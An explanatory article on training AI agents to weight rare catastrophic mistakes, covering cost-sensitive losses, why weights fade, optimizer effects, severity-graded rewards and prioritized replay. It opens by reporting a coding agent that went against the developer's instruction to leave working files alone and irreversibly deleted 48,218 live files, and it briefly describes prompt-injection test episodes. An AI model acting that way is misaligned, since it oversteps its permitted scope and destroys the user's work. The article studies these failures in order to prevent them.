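# Teaching AI agents to weight rare catastrophic mistakes above routine errors

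## What it means to weight a mistake by its cost

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moving a robot arm or running a command on a computer, and observes the results. Most agents get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts many numbers until the agent makes fewer errors on average over many examples. In an average, an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A catastrophic mistake does far more harm than an ordinary error and often can't be undone, but if it occurs once in a million actions, it has almost no influence on ordinary training. Researchers have tried to correct this by giving harmful errors more weight in training, replaying them more often, training separate networks to recognise danger, and storing lessons outside the main model.

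A case from September 2026 illustrates the problem. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told it to leave the original working files alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test its fixes. According to the fullest account, Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, entries that look like ordinary folders but lead to a folder elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions and erased the live project they led to.

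The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of those, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were due for deletion, but the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The only source for these details is the developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes as since deleted. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

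A deployed language model's parameters do not normally change as it works, so a session on another machine the morning after the accident starts with the same tendency to write the same script. For later sessions to learn from the accident, somebody has to change the model itself or the notes that the agent reads before acting. Somebody also has to decide what the lesson is. "Do not delete files" is wrong, since the job required deleting 7,332 of them. "Check whether a folder is a link before deleting its contents" is closer, though perhaps too narrow. Somebody also has to decide how much the accident should count, because the success rate does not reflect how much harm a failure does. Ten tasks out of eleven is 91%, and it would still be 91% if the eleventh had ended in a misplaced comma.

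### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training changes the network's parameters, a very large set of numbers written together as θ.

In reinforcement learning the agent tries things, and a number called the reward scores each step. One recorded step is a transition: the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. Many agents keep past transitions in a store, the replay buffer, and draw training examples from it again and again. They often also learn a value function V(s), an estimate of all the reward still to come from situation s. After each step the training procedure compares the old estimate with a better-informed one:

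δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The gap δ is the temporal-difference error, which is zero when the step turns out just as the value function predicted.

A loss measures how wrong the network was on one example; for a value function it is typically the square of δ. Training tries to make the average loss over N examples small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

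Training lowers the loss in gradient steps. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ would raise the loss fastest, so each step moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a new, small random batch of examples.

Pretraining teaches the language model behind an agent such as Claude Code to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data, which may contain demonstrations of good behaviour, trained with the same loss, or the model's own attempts at tasks, scored by a reward. For a coding task, the reward may depend only on whether the program passes its tests.

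*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of machine-learning accidents, separates two causes. The designer may have written an objective that leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. Or the objective may be right, but the agent may still choose badly because it had too little training data. Either could explain the deleted files. A reward for passing tests doesn't penalize deleting a developer's files. Even a reward that did would have taught the agent little about junctions if no training task had contained one. Weighting a mistake by its cost corrects the objective but doesn't supply the missing experience.

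### Severity, frequency and surprise

Severity is how much harm a mistake does. Frequency is how often it happens. Surprise is how far the outcome was from what the network predicted, usually measured by the temporal-difference error or −log p. An outcome can easily be high on one of these and low on another. A robot that has fallen down the same stairs fifty times predicts the fall, so its temporal-difference error is close to zero, but the fifty-first fall does as much damage as the first. A random bonus in a video game is surprising every time but harmless.

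Ordinary training responds to frequency and surprise, and to severity only if somebody adds it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical formula from safety engineering, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The invented numbers below show what can go wrong when training tracks only the probability of violations. They cover a million actions by one agent before further training and a million after. A routine error does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic one does 50,000.

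| Per million actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors (harm 1 each) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophic mistakes (harm 50,000 each) | 1 | 3 |
| Average loss, every error counting as 1 | 0.020001 | 0.010003 |
| Total harm | 70,000 | 160,000 |

The average loss has halved, so the training curve looks like an improvement even though the harm has more than doubled. Weighting a mistake by its cost means multiplying each example's loss by a number wᵢ that reflects the mistake's severity, so that the procedure minimises (1/N) Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ) instead of the unweighted average. With weights of 1 and 50,000, the average in the table would go from 0.07 to 0.16, and the curve would rise with the harm.

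The same arithmetic explains why a single example in a million barely moves a model. Suppose the training set has a million examples, one of which shows the right behaviour in front of a junction, and each batch holds a thousand. One pass through the data takes a thousand gradient steps. The junction example appears in only one of them, where it contributes a thousandth of the average gradient. The other 999 steps update θ using only routine examples.

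The loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right action, pushes harder on examples where p is low, but this does little to offset their rarity. The push on the network's score for the right action is 1 − p. If p is 0.001 in the rare case and 0.9 in a typical one, the pushes are 0.999 and 0.1, so the rare example counts for about ten ordinary ones, which is still very little among a million. A weight of 50,000 would raise its share of the total weight to nearly 5%. A large network may fit the lone example without that weight after enough passes through the data, since nothing else there contradicts it, but it could still choose the wrong action for the next folder.

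In reinforcement learning, the designer can include a large penalty for a catastrophe in the reward, say 50,000. If a catastrophe happens once in a million actions, the expected penalty is correctly 0.05 per action. But the agent learns from a sample, and over 100,000 actions it has about a 90% chance of meeting no catastrophe, in which case it estimates the expected penalty as zero. If it meets one, its estimate is 0.5 per action, ten times too high. Such difficulties are one reason some researchers treat learning to avoid catastrophes as a separate formal problem.

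### Three tests for a lesson

A method that claims to teach an agent from a catastrophic mistake has to do three things:

1. The mistake stops, and so do its close variants.
2. The agent still does the harmless things that resemble it.
3. Both results hold after further training.

Variants matter because the same accident seldom recurs in the same form. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion that involved a collision between variables. Neither headline mentions a junction. An agent that had learned only to look for junctions might have made both mistakes, although in all three cases the agent deleted a folder without establishing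 what it was.

The requirement about harmless actions guards against overgeneralization, which means avoiding safe actions because they look like the one that went wrong. An agent that refuses every deletion will never repeat the September accident, but it will also never rebuild a mirror. The useful test cases are harmless near-matches, such as an old mirror with no junctions in it, a folder of temporary build files, or a junction that the agent should remove while leaving its target alone. A tester needs to run these alongside the dangerous cases, because an agent can easily do well on one set by failing the other.

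Durability is the hardest to check because the agent has to be tested again later. It must still pass the other two tests after, say, a month of routine updates. Every round of fine-tuning changes the parameters that store the lesson, and an agent that has stopped making a mistake also stops producing examples of it. Game-playing agents have forgotten catastrophes in this way. The harmless behaviour can drift as well.

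### How many clean trials are enough

If a corrected agent rebuilds a hundred mirrors and damages nothing, we can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, sets this chance equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large, an approximation known as the rule of three. For the hundred rebuilds, the limit is about 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff apply the rule when a trial has turned up no case of a feared side effect.

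After a hundred clean mirrors, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 104 days if each takes five minutes and they run one after another. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 47,000 trials. Even 30,000 clean trials may be too few when severity is high. With the invented harm of 50,000 units, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per action would still mean 5 units of expected harm per action, five hundred times the routine harm in the table's right-hand column. Showing that the expected harm is no higher than that of routine errors would take 15 million clean trials. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target in American aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, for which the rule would require three billion clean hours.

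Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests for language models. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts (those that produce no harmful response) are enough to keep the risk of false certification under 5%. At lower rates, a clean result soon provides little evidence. For example, 520 clean prompts lower the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 23%.

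Testing whether training changed an agent's behaviour takes fewer runs than measuring how often the agent still fails. Kaur's calculation shows that the strength of a test's evidence depends on the gap between how often an unsafe system fails it and how often a safe one does. Suppose a tester builds mirrors full of junctions on which the uncorrected agent fails nine times in ten and a properly corrected one would fail once in ten. Each clean run then divides the odds that the training failed by nine, and three clean runs divide them by 729. That is good evidence that training changed the behaviour, but no evidence that the remaining failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Reports of successful training can easily confuse the two claims.

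The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often false for agents. If all 30,000 mirrors have the same folder layout, the agent may handle every one correctly for the same reason, and the run is weak evidence about any other layout. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops bounds for agents that pass through a sequence of stages, lists a shared hidden cause among the conditions that can break its own guarantee. Independence is hard to judge from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined figures from several developers and found one that came from repeated runs of a single task, and another that counted tasks on which the model had thirty attempts each. Neither count can be used as n. A 0% reported without a denominator may have been rounded, so it does not even establish that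 there were no failures.

Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be weighted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was. For a coding agent, that means comparing the whole disk before and after the task, because a test that checked only the new mirror would have passed the script that deleted the project.

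### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Most tests of agents record each task only as a pass or a fail. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. They also keep their safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in the average.

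*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a finer scale that grades an episode by the worst action the agent carried out. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. The grade depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, whether it affects other people and whether it gives someone new powers.

| Level | Worst outcome of the episode |
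|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A harmful attempt, which a control stopped |
| L2 | A reversible action affecting only the current user |
| L3 | An irreversible action affecting only the current user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an external address or shared data |
| L5 | New privileges for someone, such as standing access to a file |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that grow more severe |

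The two scoring methods differ most on spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text with delimiters so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Owiredu-Ashley ran GPT-4o mini, a small model, through 50 episodes with the defence and 50 without, in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a shared drive. With the defence, the share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 40% and episodes at L4 fell from 30 to 24, but episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three.

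A three-to-one split in severe episodes is weak evidence against spotlighting, because chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable about three times in ten if spotlighting had no effect on them. The example still shows that the verdict on spotlighting depends on how much harm we assign to each level. Averaging the level numbers gives 2.76 without spotlighting and 2.50 with it, a small improvement. But if an L3 episode counts as 1 unit of harm and each further level counts ten times as much as the one below, total harm rises from 1,304 to 2,344. An ordinal scale only ranks outcomes, so a training procedure that weights mistakes by their harm also has to specify how much worse each level is.

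In the September accident, one developer lost 48,218 files from a disk. The scale's definitions make that an L3, an irreversible action affecting only the current user, which is the same grade as deleting one email. The automatic version of the scale would probably grade the accident L0, because it counts an action as harmful only when the action advances an attacker's goal, and there was no attacker. Rabanser and colleagues' severity weights apply to accidents too, but they run from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high one, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest, far short of 50,000 times.

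Owiredu-Ashley had three frontier language models grade 188 of the episodes from plain descriptions of what the agent did. Their grades agreed closely with the automatic scale overall, but all three models graded every true L6 chain as L4 because they graded the worst single step and missed the escalation. Cost weights taken from such graders would be too low for the most severe episodes.

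## Cost weights in the training loss

The most direct way to make training respond to harm is to multiply the loss for each mistake by the mistake's severity. The idea comes from cost-sensitive learning, the study of decisions in which some errors are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the basic theory.

### The cost matrix and the stopping threshold

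A cost matrix lists what each choice costs in each possible state of the world. An agent that is about to delete a folder can go ahead or stop and ask, and the folder is either disposable or live. Suppose that a needless stop costs 1 unit and a wrongful deletion costs 100,000:

| | Folder is disposable | Folder is live |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100,000 |
| Stop and ask | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the folder is live, deleting has an expected cost of 100,000p and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p. Stopping is the better choice once p passes the point where the two are equal. With C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of a missed danger (a false negative), that point is

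p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / 100,001 ≈ 0.00001

The agent should therefore stop even if it is 99.99% sure that the folder is disposable. In a similar example from Elkan, a bank rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The formula is only useful if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 100,000 of the folders it assigns a probability of 0.00001 is live. A single accident is too little data to establish that accuracy. If a log shows one wrongful deletion in 100,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per 100,000, so the rate could be well below or well above the threshold. That rate is also an average over all folders, but the agent needs an estimate for each one. If its estimates never fall below 0.0001, it will stop at every folder, including the harmless near-matches.

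The agent also has to act on its estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small language models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then stated the cost of each error and asked for a decision. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the threshold formula applied to their own stated probabilities. Mentioning the costs also shifted those probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, which is far larger than a threshold of 0.00001.

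Fine-tuning on worked calculations brought decision errors below 2% for three of the six models when the costs appeared in a form used in training. Unfamiliar forms caused more errors. The study's largest cost ratio was 10 to 1, so its lowest threshold was 0.091, about 9,000 times the threshold for deleting folders.

### Weighting in training or moving the threshold afterwards

A classifier normally picks whichever class has a probability above 0.5. Elkan proved that multiplying the number or weight of harmless examples by C_FP/C_FN makes this cutoff give the right decisions for unequal costs. Here the factor is 1/100,000. Giving each dangerous example a weight of 100,000 instead has the same effect, since only the ratio of the weights matters.

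We can check this for the loss −log p from the previous section. If a situation is truly dangerous with probability p, and dangerous examples have weight w, the output q that minimises the expected loss is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 100,000 and p = 0.00001, q is almost exactly 0.5. The weighted network stops at 0.5 in the same situations where an unweighted network would stop at 0.00001.

The two methods agree only when the network has enough data and capacity to learn the right probabilities. Elkan recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards, partly because rebalancing had little effect on the decision trees and Bayesian classifiers of the time. Moving the threshold also lets the cost vary from one decision to the next. If a fresh backup cuts the cost of a wrongful deletion to 100, the threshold immediately rises to about 0.01, whereas a network trained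 with cost weights would need retraining.

However, a policy outputs probabilities of actions, and its probability of deleting a folder doesn't measure how likely the folder is to be in use. To use a threshold, the designer has to add an estimate of danger, perhaps from a separate network, whereas weighting the loss changes the policy directly.

### Why the effect of a weight can fade

In large neural networks, cost weights may stop mattering if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained the network from nine random starting points for each, with 1,000 passes through the data (epochs) every time. Early on, the weights clearly changed the share of test images that the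 network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear relation to it.

The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points under any one weighting. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which slightly favours the 82% figure. Still, changing the weight by a factor of thousands seems to have affected the labels about as little as changing the random starting point.

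They found the same fading when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But with the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, and people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. A weight could therefore still have a large effect in an ordinary fine-tuning run, but how large would depend on when the run stops.

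L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the final predictions, and reweighting the loss did not undo that change. For an agent with one accident on record, removing ordinary examples would be a poor substitute for giving the accident more weight, because it would discard many of the harmless cases the agent needs to get right.

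Large networks can usually classify every training example correctly, in which case the data are called separable. Even then, the loss −log p never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering it by making the model more confident. In a linear classifier, the boundary between the classes then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends only on where those examples are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a weight of 5 is equivalent to five copies of an example, and extra copies in the same place don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

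The algebra shows how the weight loses its influence. Let z be the score by which the model favours the right answer. When z is large, the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight w changes it to

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

The weight is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln w from the score. For a weight of 256, ln w is 5.5, and for a weight of 100,000 it is only 11.5. This fixed amount matters less as training raises the scores.

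Suppose a harmless example lies at −1 on a line and a dangerous one at +1, and the model's score for danger at point x is ax + b. Without weights, the boundary is at 0. The table shows how far a weight on the dangerous example moves the boundary towards the harmless example as the slope a grows. A shift of 1 would put the boundary at the harmless example.

| Loss and weight | a = 10 | a = 100 | a = 1,000 |
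|---|---|---|---|
| −log p, weight 256 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.0028 |
| −log p, weight 100,000 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.0058 |
| 1/z, weight 256 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Xu, Ye and Ruan proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) that weights change how fast a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not where it ends up. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, so the weights' effect can fade very slowly.

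They also showed that weights keep their influence on data that the model can't separate. A deletion agent could easily face such data. If its description of a folder omits whether the folder is a junction, some live folders look identical to disposable ones, and the weight permanently determines how the agent treats both. A large weight would make it stop at all of these folders. Giving the agent the missing information would be better, since it could then tell the live folders from the disposable ones.

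### Losses that keep the weight

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the usual loss. They instead use a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z once the score is high enough. The weight then moves the boundary by a fixed fraction of the distance between the examples, however confident the model becomes (last row of the table).

For one idealized setting, they proved an upper limit on the test error of this loss when the rarer class is outnumbered τ to one and given a weight close to τ³. At 10 to 1, the weight is about 1,000. In their simulations, τ³ also gave a lower error than τ, the weight that would balance the two classes. A maximum-margin classifier in the same setting misclassifies at least an eighth of a balanced test set when the imbalance is severe enough.

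They then trained networks on images of cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and on photographs of faces with four unequal groups. Their weighted loss beat the weighted standard loss by as much as 9 percentage points of test accuracy. Stopping training early helped with both losses. The smallest group in these experiments had 33 training examples, so we can't tell from the results how well the method works with only one example.

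Other researchers adjust the model's scores during training. Some add a fixed amount to the score of a class or require a larger margin for it. Wang and colleagues argue that such additions lose their effect in the same way as weights. The algebra above suggests a reason, since subtracting a constant from z is the same operation as multiplying the loss. Multiplying the scores by a factor for each class does change the final boundary. On the cats and dogs data, a method that combines both adjustments scored 2 points higher than Wang and colleagues' loss, but the difference was within the margin of error. The method needed careful tuning, since its published settings gave only 58.6% accuracy, about 10 points below its best result.

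### Where the fading result may not apply

The theory covers classifiers that keep training after they have fitted all their examples. A language model in pretraining trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and the same opening words can have many continuations, so it can't predict every next token with certainty. Fine-tuning runs are often short too, and Yamin and colleagues trained for two epochs. A cost weight is likely to have some effect in such runs.

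Value functions are different again, because they predict a number. With squared error, a perfect prediction has zero loss, so the parameters have no reason to keep growing. When the same situation can have several outcomes, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is their weighted average, so the weight keeps its effect but biases the prediction away from the true average.

Suppose one action in 100,000 ends in a catastrophe with a reward of −100,000, and the rest have a reward of 0. The true expected value is −1. If the designer also gives the catastrophe a weight of 100,000, the network learns a value of about −50,000, because the severity counts twice. The agent would then avoid an action whose expected value is the same as that of asking one needless question. Replay methods correct a similar distortion with importance weights. Including the severity only in the reward gives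 the right average, though the rare large penalty makes the estimates noisy.

### How optimizers shrink large weights

A weight of 100,000 can also cause problems within a single gradient step. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, showed that multiplying a gradient by a large number is not the same as showing the example that many times. When the example is repeated, each step reduces the error, so the next gradient is smaller, but a single multiplied step uses only the first gradient.

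Suppose an ordinary step on a linear model with squared loss removes 1% of the error. Repeating the step 100,000 times reduces the error to practically zero. Multiplying the step by a weight of 100,000 instead moves the prediction by 1,000 times the original error, so it overshoots the target by 999 times that error. Karampatziakis and Langford derived formulas for linear models that directly compute the result of many tiny steps. On four text-classification datasets, in a single pass through the data, their method predicted better than multiplying the step by the weight and was less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the length of the steps.

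Neural-network training usually prevents such jumps with gradient clipping, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as almost standard for large language models. If the length of the gradient g exceeds a limit c, the procedure replaces it with

g · c / ‖g‖

Gradient clipping shortens any batch gradient longer than a limit c to length c and keeps its direction. Yamin and colleagues used a limit of 1.0 and batches of eight examples. Suppose each example's gradient has length 1 before weighting. A rare example then contributes 1/8 to the batch average without a weight, and 12,500 with a weight of 100,000. Clipping reduces the whole batch gradient to length 1, which leaves the rare example with a contribution of about 1 and an effective weight of about 8. A weight of 100 would have almost the same effect. Clipping also makes the contributions of the other seven examples 12,500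 times smaller, so the agent learns almost nothing from them in that step.

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, a widely used optimizer that has a similar effect. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Apart from some small corrections, it moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. If the designer multiplies every loss by 100,000, m and √v both grow by that factor, so the step doesn't change.

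Increasing the weight on one example increases its effect on an Adam update, but only up to a limit. At the default settings, a new gradient makes up 10% of Adam's running average of gradients, and its square makes up 0.1% of the running average of squared gradients. If a parameter's past gradients have averaged zero, with an average square of 1, and the rare example's gradient equals its weight, then a weight of 1 moves the parameter by 0.1 learning rates, a weight of 100 moves it by 3.0, and a weight of 100,000 moves it by 3.16. No weight here can have more than about 32 times the effect of a weight of 1.

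The large weight also slows the learning of everything else that depends on the same parameters. It leaves a parameter's √v at about 3,000, so ordinary gradients move that parameter thousands of times less than before, and v needs about 16,000 steps to return to normal. Clipping the gradient before Adam uses it, as is common, prevents most of this slowdown but further reduces the weight's effect. Adam and clipping both limit each step separately, so spreading the example over many batches gets around these limits, while increasing the weight does not.

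### Weighting preferences and rewards by severity

Developers often train language models on judgments of which response is better or on a reward for each response, and either can take the severity of errors into account. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of 21 open-weight models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Differences in error rate left 64.5% of the variation in the models' severity profiles unexplained, which is a reason to measure severity separately from error rate.

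In *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026) fine-tuned ten small models with a weighted version of the ordinary loss. A classifier estimated how likely each patient's question was to be non-critical, neutral or critical, and these probabilities set the weight of the doctor's answer in the loss. The weight could range from 0.5 to 1.5 in the best configuration. One of the models, AraGPT2-Base, scored 59.7% with standard fine-tuning and 66.1% with the weights.

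Severity probably doesn't explain the gain. The classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and its probabilities were often nearly equal. For a question about a lump in the neck, it gave 32%, 32% and 36%, which produces a weight of 1.02, while a swollen gum caused by tooth decay gets 0.96. Alansary and colleagues also report no separate score for critical cases, so we can't tell whether the models improved where errors are most dangerous.

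Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for learning from preferences. It trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, Δ measures how much more strongly the model prefers the chosen response over the rejected one than a frozen copy of the original model does. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ converts a score into a probability and β is a constant. *AgentHER* (2026), which builds training pairs from agents' failed attempts, multiplies each pair's loss by a severity weight between 0.3 and 1.0, so the largest weight is just over three times the smallest.

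Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, instead demanded a larger Δ for pairs in which the rejected response contained a more serious error. Their model describes images, and the errors are things it invents, such as an object that isn't there. They compared several versions on a test of invented objects, where lower scores are better:

| Training | Invented-object score |
|---|---|
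| None | 53.0 |
| Standard DPO | 37.7 |
| DPO with severity weights | 38.0 |
| DPO with severity margin, first version | 36.0 |
| DPO with severity margin, second version | 40.3 |

Severity made little difference, which is unsurprising given the settings. With β = 0.1 and a maximum margin of 0.5, the margin changes the score inside σ by only 0.05 for the most severe pair. At the start of training, that makes the pair's gradient 2.5% larger than in standard DPO. Even the small differences may have other causes, because the versions with a margin also used different training pairs and Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The test also counted invented objects without grading how serious they were.

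Graded judgments may help more when they train a reward model, a network that scores responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained on how much better one response was than another. It misranked 282 test pairs, compared with 433 for a standard reward model. Its mistakes had an average margin of 0.50, while the standard model's averaged 3.83. The margins are harder to interpret because the two training methods may put scores on different scales. A confident misranking is also not necessarily harmful.

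In reinforcement learning, designers can subtract a larger penalty for a worse error. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) subtracts 3.0 for advice that is dangerous given the patient's condition and 1.5 for missing a critical question, then limits the total reward to a fixed range. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several conversations and compares each one's reward with the group average. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of a penalty much as Adam does. If seven of eight conversations get equal rewards and the eighth gets a penalty, the eighth has a relative score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 3 or 100,000.

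A larger weight can even lower the quality it is meant to raise. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to produce diagrams of business processes. Giving more weight to pragmatic quality, roughly how easy a diagram is to understand, lowered Llama 3.1's pragmatic quality score by 0.12 compared with another reward. The weights partly worked for a Qwen model, but they always lowered another quality.

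The best evidence that severity-based rewards reduce harm comes from OpenAI. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of GPT-5, in which the reward is a response's helpfulness, h, multiplied by its safety score, s. Helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for a response that follows the rules, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe from a model trained with this reward than from one trained to refuse unsafe requests. They found the model trained with this reward more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

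The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an earlier model, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled comparison also showed a shift toward milder failures. The new training in that comparison also taught the model to give partial answers and rewarded it for useful alternatives, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from grading severity.

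The reward also has a floor of 0, so a disastrous response scores the same as a safe but useless one. If a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safe partial answer has 0.8, the full answer has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of a severe violation is below 20%. This threshold weights a violation four times as heavily as a false alarm, because a violation loses the 0.8 that the partial answer would have earned, while an unnecessary partial answer loses 0.2.

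## Replaying rare failures more often

An agent with a replay buffer can train on a rare failure more often instead of giving it a larger weight. On average, drawing an example ten times as often changes the gradient as much as multiplying its loss by ten. But the repeated draws spread that change over many ordinary steps, so Adam and gradient clipping don't cancel it.

Most replay is uniform: every stored transition has the same chance of selection. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, stores its last million transitions and trains on a random batch of 32 after every four new ones. It therefore replays each transition about eight times before discarding it, whether the transition is a catastrophe or an uneventful step. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the uniform draw with one that favours surprising transitions.

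### How prioritized replay works

DQN's value function, Q(s, a), depends on the action as well as the situation, so its temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Prioritized replay treats the size of this error as a rough measure of how much the network can still learn from the transition. Training repeats three steps:

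1. The agent acts, and the buffer stores the new transition with the highest priority so far, which guarantees at least one replay soon.
2. The sampler draws a batch, choosing transition i with probability P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, where p_i is the transition's priority.
3. The training procedure computes δ for each transition in the batch, updates the network, and records |δ| plus a small constant as the transition's new priority.

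The constant keeps every transition's chance of selection above zero. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect that chance, from no effect at α = 0 to direct proportion at α = 1. Schaul and colleagues used 0.6, which makes a transition with a tenfold larger error about four times as likely to be selected. Transitions outside the batch keep their old priorities, because recomputing a million errors after every step would be too slow.

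A rank-based variant sorts the buffer by |δ| and sets p_i = 1/rank(i). The largest error gets a priority of 1 and the next largest gets 1/2, even if the largest is a thousand times bigger. This protects training from outliers, but it also ignores how much larger the error from a catastrophe is than the error from a routine mistake.

Uneven sampling also distorts averages. If an action sometimes ends well and sometimes badly, the surprising outcomes turn up too often in training and pull the learned value towards them. To correct this, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight

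w_i = (1 / (N·P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1, a transition that appears 16 times as often as under uniform sampling counts a sixteenth as much each time. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 and raised it steadily to 1, on the reasoning that the bias matters most near the end of training.

### Faster learning on games

The first test was an artificial problem, the Blind Cliffwalk, in which the agent has to pick the right one of two actions n times in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode with no reward, and completing the run earns a reward of 1, so random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Schaul and colleagues filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions. For n = 16, that gives 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. Prioritized replay learned the correct values with orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform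 replay. However, the rare event in this problem is a success, and the method replays the many similar failures less often.

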